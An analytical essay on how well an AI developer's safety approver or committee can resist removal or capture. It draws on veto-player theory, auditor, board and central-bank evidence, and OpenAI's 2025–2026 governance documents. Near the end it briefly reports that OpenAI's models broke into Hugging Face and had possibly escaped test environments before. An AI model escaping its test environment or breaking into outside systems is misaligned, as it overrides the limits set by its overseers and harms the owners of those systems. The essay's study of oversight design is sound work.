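Political scientists have a related theory about veto players. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change generally gets harder as the number of veto players grows and their views diverge, but an extra veto player does not always make a difference.

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis calls a veto player "absorbed" if its preferences lie between those of the others, because it will then accept every change that they all accept. For example, France's president has to sign government decrees, but this matters little when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. When the socialist François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, so the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary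 laws, which he could not veto.

A scale of access to a model, where 0 is no release and 10 is publishing the weights, can show how this works for an approver. The model is unreleased, so the status quo is 0. The developer's ideal is 8. Only the developer can make proposals, and each side accepts any proposal that is closer to its ideal than 0 is.

A panel whose ideal is 5 accepts anything below 10, so the developer proposes its own ideal, 8, and the panel accepts. The panel has no effect on the outcome, even though it is much more cautious than the developer. A panel whose ideal is 3 accepts anything below 6, so the developer proposes something just short of 6. If this panel could make the proposal, it would offer 3, and the developer would accept because it prefers 3 to nothing. Much of an approver's power therefore depends on whether it can attach conditions to its consent or can only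 say yes or no.

If a second panel with an ideal of 5 joins the one with an ideal of 3, the developer needs the consent of both. The second panel adds no protection, because it accepts every proposal that the first accepts. It would matter only if the first panel's members left or changed their minds.

An approver that the developer appoints is likely to be absorbed, meaning that its separate consent rarely changes the outcome. Tsebelis makes this point about parliaments that choose their own government, because the same coalition controls both. Still, preferences vary by subject, as in his example of governing parties that agree about pensions but not about schools. A panel could share the developer's view of chatbots but disagree sharply about a model that helps with biology, and its record on chatbots would not show that disagreement.

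Veto players can also protect an approver. Tsebelis argues that courts interpret laws more freely when many parties with different aims must agree to overrule a court. If the two houses of a legislature want to change a ruling in opposite directions, the ruling stands. The same applies to an approver when parties who want different things share the power to curb it. However, the difficulty of the formal procedure probably does not fully explain which institutions survive. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) note that Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished institutions that held a veto while Australia and Germany kept theirs, and that comparative studies doubt whether rigid constitutions fully explain the difference.

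### The price of a new approver

Aghion and Tirole briefly consider a boss who delegates a decision but can take it back at a cost. She takes it back only when the stakes are higher than the cost. They compare this with impeaching a president or taking over a company to get rid of its managers. The following example, with invented numbers, applies the idea to a developer that wants to remove an approver.

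If an approver refuses a release and the developer obeys, the developer loses profits of L. The developer can instead replace the approver, which takes t months. It then loses d in profits for each month of waiting and bears a fixed cost K for severance, lawyers and bad publicity. The new approver consents with probability q.

If the new approver consents, the developer has lost dt + K in total. If the new approver also refuses, the developer gives up and has lost L + K. So the expected cost of replacing the approver is:

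K + q × dt + (1 − q) × L

Replacing the approver costs the developer less than L, the cost of obeying, when **L is greater than dt + K/q**. The formula applies when L is at least dt, since a late release cannot cost the developer more than no release. Allowing a third or fourth approver would not lower the threshold, because a developer that was only just willing to replace the first would, after waiting t months, have too little left to gain from trying again.

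Suppose d is $100 million and K is $200 million. If the developer can remove the approver at will, it might need only a month to install a successor chosen for being agreeable, so t is 1 and q is 0.9. The threshold is then $100 million + $222 million, or about $322 million. The developer obeys refusals that cost it less than this and replaces the approver if a refusal would cost more.

Now suppose the approver has a protected term, so the developer has to wait or litigate for 24 months, and someone else has a say in choosing the successor, which lowers q to 0.6. The threshold rises to about $2.73 billion ($2.4 billion + $333 million).

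Nearly all of this increase comes from the wait. With a 24-month wait and a successor as agreeable as before, the threshold would still be about $2.62 billion. But strict enough control over the choice of successor can matter just as much, because a developer gains little from dismissing an approver if it expects the same answer from the next one. If the developer could dismiss the approver within a month but a neutral body chose the replacement, and the replacement had only a 10 per cent chance of consenting, the threshold would be $2.1 billion.

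The threshold can also be expressed as the months of earnings a refused model has left. Suppose the model would have earned the developer $100 million a month until a newer one displaced it. Under at-will removal, the developer replaces the approver if the model has more than about 3.2 months left. Under the protected term, it does so only if the model has more than 27 months left. Few developers would spend two years trying to remove an approver over a model that will be outdated in one, but they might do so for the sake of later models. The formula covers only a single refusal, so in that case it understates what they stand to gain.

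The formula doesn't account for how dangerous a model is, so an approver with a threshold of $322 million can stop a dangerous model that few customers want, but not an equally dangerous one worth $1 billion.

### Consent without a threat

The approver of that $1 billion model thinks it is unsafe, but can be dismissed at will. Refusing would delay the release by a month and create a 10 per cent chance that the approver's replacement also refuses. An approver who refused would lose the job and any say over the next model.

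If the approver values stopping this release five times as much as staying in office, then, ignoring the month's delay, refusing is worth a tenth of five, or half the value of the seat the approver would lose. So the approver consents, perhaps after asking for a few extra safeguards. This isn't necessarily cowardice, because someone who cared only about safety might reason that it was better to stay and influence the next release than to lose the post over this one.

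This can happen without anyone threatening the approver, who only has to know the rules on dismissal and roughly what the model is worth. With the protected term, the developer would accept a refusal that cost it $1 billion, so the approver could refuse and keep the seat.

The developer never dismisses the approver in either case, so the two are hard for outsiders to tell apart. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates is a misleading measure of real authority unless one corrects for proposals that subordinates held back because they knew the boss would say no. For an approver, the equivalent would be refusals that it drafted and never sent, or safeguards that it requested and then dropped.

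### Waiting for seats to fall vacant

A developer may be able to get a release approved without dismissing anyone from the panel. Suppose the panel has five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each year, and a release needs three votes in favour. The developer fills each vacancy, does not reappoint members who voted against release, and always finds a replacement who will consent. These assumptions favour the developer, and the example is again only illustrative.

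If the panel refuses a release by 5–0, the developer needs three new members. The third vacancy comes after two to three years, depending on when the next term ends. If the vote was 3–2, the developer needs to replace only one of the three who refused. It can do so when the next term ends, or later if the terms of members who consented end first.

| Vote to refuse | Refusing members to replace | How long the refusal lasts | Average, if seats expire in random order |
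|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 3 | 2 to 3 years | 2.5 years |
| 4–1 | 2 | 1 to 3 years | 1.9 years |
| 3–2 | 1 | up to 3 years | 1 year |

If each month of delay costs the developer $100 million, waiting out a unanimous refusal would cost between $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion, while waiting out a 3–2 refusal would cost $1.2 billion on average. Because a split panel is so much less expensive to wait out, the developer has reason to find one or two sympathetic members before any dispute begins.

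If all five members instead have one-year terms that end on the same day, the developer can replace the whole panel at once. A refusal then lasts at most 12 months, and six on average, whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. Every member also faces a decision by the developer within the year on whether to keep them, which brings back the problem of members consenting without being threatened. With five-year terms, one of which ends each year, only one member at a time is that close to renewal. A ban on second terms would stop that member from trying to please the developer to win reappointment, but the member might still hope for a job there afterwards.

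Staggering terms does not always make a refusal last longer. If five-year terms all ended together, a refusal at a random moment would last 2.5 years on average whatever the vote, much longer than a 3–2 refusal would last under staggered terms. But the developer would know when the terms end. It could hold back its most contentious model until the month before, accept a brief refusal, and apply again to an entirely new panel.

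The estimates also change if the developer cannot be sure its appointees will consent. If each one has a 60 per cent chance of consenting, the first three all consent only about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so most unanimous refusals would still stand after the third vacancy was filled. Leaving seats empty would not help the developer, because a release would still need three votes.

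### What the models leave out

In the removal example, a higher threshold gives the panel more protection, but it also protects mistaken refusals. A panel that would cost the developer at least $2.73 billion to replace can block a harmless or very useful model and lose little by doing so. Even a panel acting in good faith may be too cautious, because people may blame it for a disaster it allowed and never hear about the benefits it prevented. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the predominant view in political science that countries with more veto players are better able to commit to a policy but less able to adapt it. The removal model includes the gain from commitment but leaves out the loss of flexibility. An appeal to a second neutral body would restore some flexibility without letting the developer itself overrule the panel.

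The example includes reputation only as part of K, a fixed sum. But the reputational loss could grow with each dismissal, and concern for reputation could make the developer either more or less likely to dismiss an approver. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss who deals with many subordinates over time may stay out of minor matters to build a reputation for intervening only when it is important. A developer could likewise accept an expensive refusal to show customers and regulators that its panel has real power. It could also dismiss one approver at a loss to deter the next one from refusing, which would be irrational under the formula because it covers only one refusal at a time.

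The model leaves out employees. If a hundred senior researchers would resign over the dismissal of a respected approver, K is much larger than any legal bill, and management may not find out how large until after the dismissal. But many employees own shares in the company, and a refusal that wipes out the value of those shares could turn them against the approver.

The most serious omission is probably rival developers. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, each month of delay costs the developer more, so both d and L rise. With d at $300 million instead of $100 million, the at-will threshold rises from $322 million to about $522 million, but a refusal that used to cost $300 million might now cost $900 million, so the developer would replace the approver over a refusal it would previously have obeyed. The approver also has less reason to refuse, since the public will face much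 the same danger from the competitor's model. An approver with authority over all the leading developers could solve this problem within its jurisdiction, but a single company's approver could not, however secure its position.

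## Experiments and statistics on appointment, pay and dismissal

The replacement-cost formula depends on how often a hand-picked successor would consent. The worked example used an assumed rate of nine times in ten, but nobody has measured this rate for an AI developer. There is better evidence on pollution auditors, company directors and central bank governors, who may all have to displease the people who appoint, pay or can dismiss them.

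### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up a system of outside environmental audits. Each highly polluting plant had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could close a plant that exceeded pollution limits and decertify an auditor who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

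These safeguards did not work well. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

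Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audits and randomly chose 233 of them for new rules, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
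- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also had the same colleges visit a sample of these plants, to check the auditors' honesty under both systems.

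Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' figures also clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
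|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, which left roughly one false pass in every 20 readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself and test whether the new scheme had simply attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant had not chosen or paid it. This is the most useful result for anyone designing an approver, because it suggests that choosing honest people is not enough if the terms of their work reward leniency.

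The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how much the readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped, though Duflo and her co-authors give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

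The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit. So honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

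### Four changes at once

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central pool pays but the plant still picks the auditor, auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency. If somebody else picks the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work, the auditor will still skip that work. And an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing the work.

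There is suggestive evidence about two of the parts. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling through the first year. This fits with bonuses making auditors more truthful, but the bonuses began at all the treated plants at the same time, so no comparison group shows what would have happened without them. There are also tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at untreated plants after one of their clients there had received a repeat visit, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

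Somebody who wants AI developers to pay into a common fund can therefore cite the Gujarat trial as evidence for a package that includes independent assignment and repeat tests, but not for the fund alone. The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and her co-authors acknowledge that the people doing the repeat tests might eventually collude with the auditors, which would recreate the original problem among those who check the auditors' work.

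### Directors who joined after the chief executive

The best-known statistics on appointment alone come from company boards. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. A chief executive usually has some say in who joins, and shareholders almost always elect the company's candidates. A board with six co-opted directors out of ten has a co-option score of 0.6.

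The sample covers American companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 1996 to 2010, about 18,000 company-years. The average score was 0.47, yet 69 per cent of directors counted as independent in the usual sense, meaning roughly that they did not work for the company or have other significant ties to it.

Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after a bad year for the company's shares. When co-option was one standard deviation higher (about three more seats on a ten-member board), this link was almost two-thirds weaker. The chief executive's pay was also 7 per cent higher, or about $345,000 a year, but no more closely tied to performance. Capital investment was about 3 per cent higher. That could mean executives were using shareholders' money to enlarge their companies for their own benefit, but Coles and his co-authors concede that their data cannot show whether the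 spending was wasteful.

The dismissal figures use a rough measure. Companies often describe a dismissal as a resignation, so the researchers counted any departure before age 60 as forced. This includes some people who left by choice and misses older people who were forced out.

The usual measure of independence predicted very little about how closely boards supervised. Among directors who joined after the chief executive, independent ones seemed no stricter than the rest. Boards with a larger share of independent directors who were there before the chief executive tended to supervise more closely. This suggests that a panel of respected outsiders approving an AI developer's decisions could be lenient if the developer's management had picked them, even if none of them worked there.

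Madison thought that judges would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. Coles and his co-authors got similar results whether or not they gave more weight to co-opted directors who had served longer, which offers no support for the idea that loyalty fades. This is a weak test, since the weighted and unweighted scores are statistically almost the same. Directors must also be renominated to keep their seats, unlike the judges Madison had in mind.

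These findings are correlations, because nobody assigned directors to boards at random. If a chief executive has rescued a failing company, for example, the board may forgive her a bad year and pay her well because she would be hard to replace. If she also stays long enough for most of the directors to be replaced, co-option would go with high pay and job security without causing either. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies but not a change like this one. They also allowed for how long the chief executive had served, which deals with only part of the problem.

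A better test became possible in 2002, when the two main American stock exchanges began to require that most of a company's directors be independent. Companies that fell short added new directors, who counted as co-opted because they arrived after the chief executive. The rule therefore raised co-option for a reason largely unrelated to the chief executive's performance. The effect on pay was still clear. The effect on dismissals was in the same direction but barely met a loose standard of statistical significance, and the effect on investment could have been chance. Other reforms came at the same time, so the researchers had to estimate their effects and subtract them.

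Researchers disagree about whether co-option is bad for companies. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes two readings: friendly boards protect managers at shareholders' expense, or they make it safe to try new things. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* supports the second with evidence that companies with such boards innovate more. Both may be right, since a manager who doesn't fear dismissal is freer to waste money and to take promising risks. But in an ordinary company, shareholders bear most of the loss if a risk goes wrong. An approver of AI models acts partly on behalf of people who own no shares, so evidence that lenient boards encourage bold projects offers little reassurance about lenient approvers.

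*How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) links co-opted boards to provisions that make it harder for an outsider to buy the company and replace its managers. If the paper is right, a chief executive who influences appointments may get directors who judge her leniently and can also help to block other ways of removing her, such as a takeover.

### Central banks in law and in practice

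Governments are often tempted to keep interest rates low before an election and deal with the inflation later. Many have therefore handed control of interest rates to a central bank whose governor they cannot easily overrule. A developer with an approver is in much the same position, because it too has created a restraint that it may come to regret.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story in which Frog tries to stop himself and Toad from eating cookies by putting them in a box, tying it with string and putting it on a high shelf. Toad points out each time that they could still get at the cookies. Each legal protection for an approver similarly makes removal slower and harder without making it impossible.

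The researchers read the central bank laws of 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989. They scored 16 features of each law from 0 to 1. A governor's term scores 1 if it is longer than eight years and 0 if it is shorter than four. A law scores 0.83 if it allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if it lets the government dismiss the governor unconditionally. They also counted how often each country changed its governor, and surveyed specialists about how the law worked in practice in 23 countries.

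In industrial countries, inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence. Developing countries showed no such relationship, but those that changed central bank governors more often had higher inflation. Cukierman and his co-authors concluded that practice differed more from the law in developing countries. They gave two general reasons why practice can differ from the law. No law covers every possible dispute, so tradition or political power settles the rest. Officials may also ignore even a clear law.

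The legal result is weaker evidence about dismissal than it seems. Rules on the governor's appointment, term, dismissal and outside jobs together make up only 20 per cent of the overall index, while limits on lending to the government make up half. If a country switched from allowing dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy to letting the government dismiss the governor unconditionally, its score on that item would fall from 0.83 to 0. But the item is one of four in its group, so the overall index would fall by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the Gujarat trial, the index combines several protections, so a country could score well even if its government could easily dismiss the governor.

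### Whether dismissals cause inflation

Later research has given less support to the result for developing countries. High inflation may itself lead to governors being dismissed. Using data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, found that governors were more likely to lose their posts when inflation was high, around elections and in times of political instability. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on dismissals, turnover no longer had a statistically significant link with inflation across countries. They concluded that turnover is a poor measure of independence.

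*Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) had already found that turnover was often no longer linked to inflation once other differences between countries were taken into account. Where the link remained, it depended on including countries with very high inflation.

Turnover can also mislead in the opposite direction, since a governor may stay in office for a long time by being obedient, like the approver who consents without ever being threatened. Counting departures also doesn't distinguish governors dismissed for doing the job badly from those dismissed for doing it too well.

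*When is a central bank governor replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010) later examined the circumstances in which governors were replaced before their legal terms ended. Such replacements are more suspicious than scheduled ones. Political and regime instability helped to predict them, which makes it harder to attribute later inflation to the dismissals, since an unstable government can cause both.

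*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* directly examines political motives in 132 changes of governor in 28 advanced and emerging economies since 2000. Actual and expected inflation were both higher and less stable under governors whose appointments were politically motivated. Professional forecasters also tended to expect these governors to respond less firmly to changes in inflation. This suggests that observers doubted the governors' willingness to resist political pressure, as would be expected if the appointments were captured. But governments that install an ally may also overspend or have other economic troubles, so the association could exaggerate the effect of the appointment.

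This study also covers cases where a government waits for a governor's term to end and then appoints an ally, which a count of dismissals would leave out. A developer can do the same by waiting for a panel's seats to fall vacant.

### Few decisions and rare failures

The Gujarat researchers had more than 13,000 pollution readings from audit reports. There are few leading AI developers, and each makes only a few major training and release decisions a year. If serious failures are also rare, it will take a very long time to learn which kind of approver works better by comparing outcomes.

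Suppose that five developers each make 12 covered decisions a year, and that half of the decisions go to an approver that management picks and half to an independent one. Suppose also that serious harm follows 2 per cent of the decisions sent to management's approver and 1 per cent of those sent to the independent one. These numbers are invented, but the benefit they describe is large, since independence halves the risk. A trial with the usual standards, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, would need about 4,600 decisions. At 60 a year, that would take about 77 years, and both the models and the approvers would change greatly in that time.

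More frequent failures would be quicker to study. False reports were common in Gujarat, so two years were enough to detect a change. A second evaluator could likewise repeat a random fifth of the safety tests on AI models and count how often the first evaluator's results were too favourable. The results would be harder to interpret than a pollution reading from a chimney, because a model's score depends on the tools and time a tester gives it, and two honest evaluators can disagree. Even so, the Gujarat evidence applies best to the accuracy of the facts that reach an approver.

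The Gujarat evidence applies less well to the approver's decision. The law there limited plants to 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, so a measurement could settle whether a plant complied. No such number exists for the overall danger of an AI model, so two panels could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to allow a release.

No one sees what a refused model would have done, either. If the approver allows a release and a disaster follows, the mistake is obvious, but if it refuses, no disaster follows whether the model was dangerous or harmless. A competitor's release of a similar model would give some evidence, but the two models might have different safeguards and users. It is therefore hard to tell whether a refusal was too cautious or prevented a catastrophe, and a developer that wants to replace its approver can always claim that the approver was too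 cautious.

Assigning AI assessors at random would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while OpenAI's agreements cover four assessors. With so few, each would expect to work with the same developer again soon, and might not want to upset it even if someone else assigned them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should perhaps last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI assessor surely would need that time. Longer assignments would save effort but give the assessor and developer more time to grow close.

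The measure of co-option has a different problem. In a company whose founder is still chief executive, nearly every director joined after the chief executive, so nearly every board would score close to 1, whether its members were strict or compliant. One would have to find out who proposed each member and whether management could have blocked the choice. Co-opted boards seemed to let chief executives invest more. This is the finding closest to a release decision, since it resembles letting a developer release more, but it is also the weakest, because it did not hold up in the test based on the 2002 rules.

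Central banks are more like an approver, since their job is to refuse something a powerful party wants now for the sake of a later benefit. But they make decisions all year, and inflation figures come out every month. A government that overrules its central bank can expect prices to rise within a few years, whereas a developer that overrules its approver may see no harm, because most risky releases could turn out fine even if the approver was right about the risk. The developer may then have one less reason not to overrule the approver again.

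Results also have to meet a higher standard when failures are rare and severe. The Gujarat reforms were a success even though about one reading in 20 was still a false pass, because a textile plant that wrongly passes one audit does limited damage and is visited again within months. If the same share of safety reports on frontier models were falsely reassuring, and one of those models could do lasting harm, an 80 per cent improvement might not be nearly enough.

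## What OpenAI's documents let its safety committee stop

AI developers make too few major decisions for statistics to show which kind of approver works best, so a lot depends on each company's written rules. OpenAI's are worth reading closely because the attorneys general of two states negotiated over some of them in 2025. The rules let the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, stop the company from releasing a model.

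OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, according to an update on its voluntary safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025). At first the committee only made recommendations. That September, it became an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

A year later OpenAI reorganised. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it with a stake of only 26 per cent. That control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, and each agreed not to object in return for commitments. California's are in a signed agreement, its Attorney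 General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a very similar set.

### From test results to a release

OpenAI's procedure for releasing a model is in its Preparedness Framework. The version of April 2025 was still in force in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI safety advocates who opposed the reorganisation. Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be much better at hacking than the last one:

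1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a report on the model's capabilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has reached the "High" threshold for hacking, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and how well they work. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.
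4. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group cannot block a release by withholding its advice, because the framework allows the chief executive to decide without it. A release also doesn't have to wait for the committee. If Altman approves a model on Monday and staff release it on Tuesday, directors who meet on Wednesday can only order OpenAI to withdraw it, which is too late if its weights are public.

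### A halting right, and perhaps an approval right

The California memorandum gives the committee more power than the framework does. Under paragraph 11, the committee itself can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power is broad because the committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

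The breadth of the committee's power matters because management can loosen the rules, and the committee could still refuse a release if it did. The framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more cautious than the rival and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

OpenAI goes further in paragraph 9, where it promises a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

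How much this adds depends on the contract, which OpenAI has not published. A mere right to object would repeat paragraph 11, which is one reason to think that the committee must consent before a release. But the new right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, and in the published practice, the chief executive decided and the committee could step in afterwards. "Effective" might only mean that the committee's decision prevails in the end, whether or not anyone has to seek its approval first.

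In May 2026, Kolter testified about the committee's practice in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that its requests for more data before a "final review" had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

The informal delays are more revealing than the formal ones. If a model waits while directors ask for data, the committee has something close to an approval right in practice, whatever the contract provides. But the company may have waited as a courtesy, and could refuse to when a launch date mattered more. The public does not know which models Kolter meant or how much the delays cost. If they cost little, the company's lack of resistance is weak evidence that the committee could delay a model worth billions.

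Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thought the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. He also found it unusual for a non-profit with a minority stake to oversee a company in this way.

### Training and internal use

The halting clause mentions only the release of models, but the committee could argue that its power extends further. Paragraph 9 puts the committee in charge of overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", and the promised approval right covers actions relating to those practices. Paragraph 11 also lets the committee require "mitigation measures", which plausibly include a ban on internet access during training.

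A lawyer for the company could answer that the clause allows nothing more drastic than halting a release, and that stopping a training run is more drastic. Even if the committee's lawyer won, the committee might have power over how OpenAI trains models in general, but OpenAI might not need its approval for any particular run.

The Preparedness Framework covers training and some internal use, but it leaves those decisions to management. It defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

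OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026, and Not For Private Gain objects that the company had not updated the framework first and was improvising its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes that summer's training pauses as steps the company took, which doesn't show whether the committee had a role in them.

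In November, OpenAI explained how it decides whether its protections are sufficient at each stage, from training to release. It wrote that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the committee. To give an approver a right over training, the wording would have to be "must" instead of "may".

### Who could remove the committee's members

The memorandum names Kolter as the committee's first chair under the new structure and bars the chair from sitting on the company's board. It does not specify who chooses the other members, how long anyone serves or who can dismiss them. A board normally appoints its own committees and can change their membership. Unless OpenAI's internal rules provide otherwise, the Foundation's board could therefore replace Kolter as chair by an ordinary vote.

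Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Altman is on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most of the people who would make that decision are company directors themselves.

On safety and security, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties, partly from the company's chief compliance officer. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David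 Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

Paul Christiano, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He sits on the committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. A day after joining, he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

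Christiano would count as a co-opted director in research on company boards, because he joined under the current chief executive. His statement shows how little that label reveals about a particular person. The statement also gives him some protection, since removing him after a disputed release would attract attention. But no published rule provides that protection, and a less prominent member might not have it.

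Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that, within a year of the reorganisation, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, should not sit on the company's board. California more narrowly requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the non-profit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors also had to leave the company's board by late October 2026.

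Money and staff are another weak point. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The company must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about how much that is. So the committee may be able to get more help by asking, but from people whose careers depend on the company. The Foundation also has a financial interest in releases, because its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion.

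Kolter can attend all the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything more they get about safety and security. This makes it hard for management to keep from him anything it tells the board, but he can still miss what management doesn't tell the board or hasn't noticed. For example, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Outsiders do not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments.

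### What the attorneys general can enforce

Both sides must consent in writing to end the memorandum, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If OpenAI moved the committee to the company, for example, California's attorney general could sue.

The committee's powers are less secure than its existence. Paragraph 11 says the committee "has and will continue to have" its halting power, but the next sentence requires OpenAI to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The attorney general could argue that the first sentence forbids OpenAI from taking the power away. OpenAI could reply that the notice requirement would be pointless if it could not change the committee's powers after giving notice.

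OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must give at least 21 days' notice in those cases, but there is no minimum notice period for changes to the committee's authority. These notice requirements don't give the attorney general a veto, but they are still useful because the attorney general also supervises charities under California law and may have time to go to court before a change takes effect.

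The promised contract has a similar weakness. It is between the Foundation and the company, whose boards are nearly the same, so the two could agree to weaken it. They would have to send any material amendment to the attorney general "promptly", which could mean after signing it. Only an amendment that changed the committee's authority would require advance notice. The Foundation can appoint the company's directors only while it holds the Class N shares, which its board can decide to give up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers and the committee's contract will survive the company's planned stock market listing.

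The memorandum does not let an attorney general order the committee to halt a release. An attorney general can defend the committee's power to refuse a release, but directors who never use that power do not obviously breach the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, and could in principle sue directors who neglected the mission. A suit over a single release would be hard to win, because courts are generally reluctant to second-guess directors' judgment.

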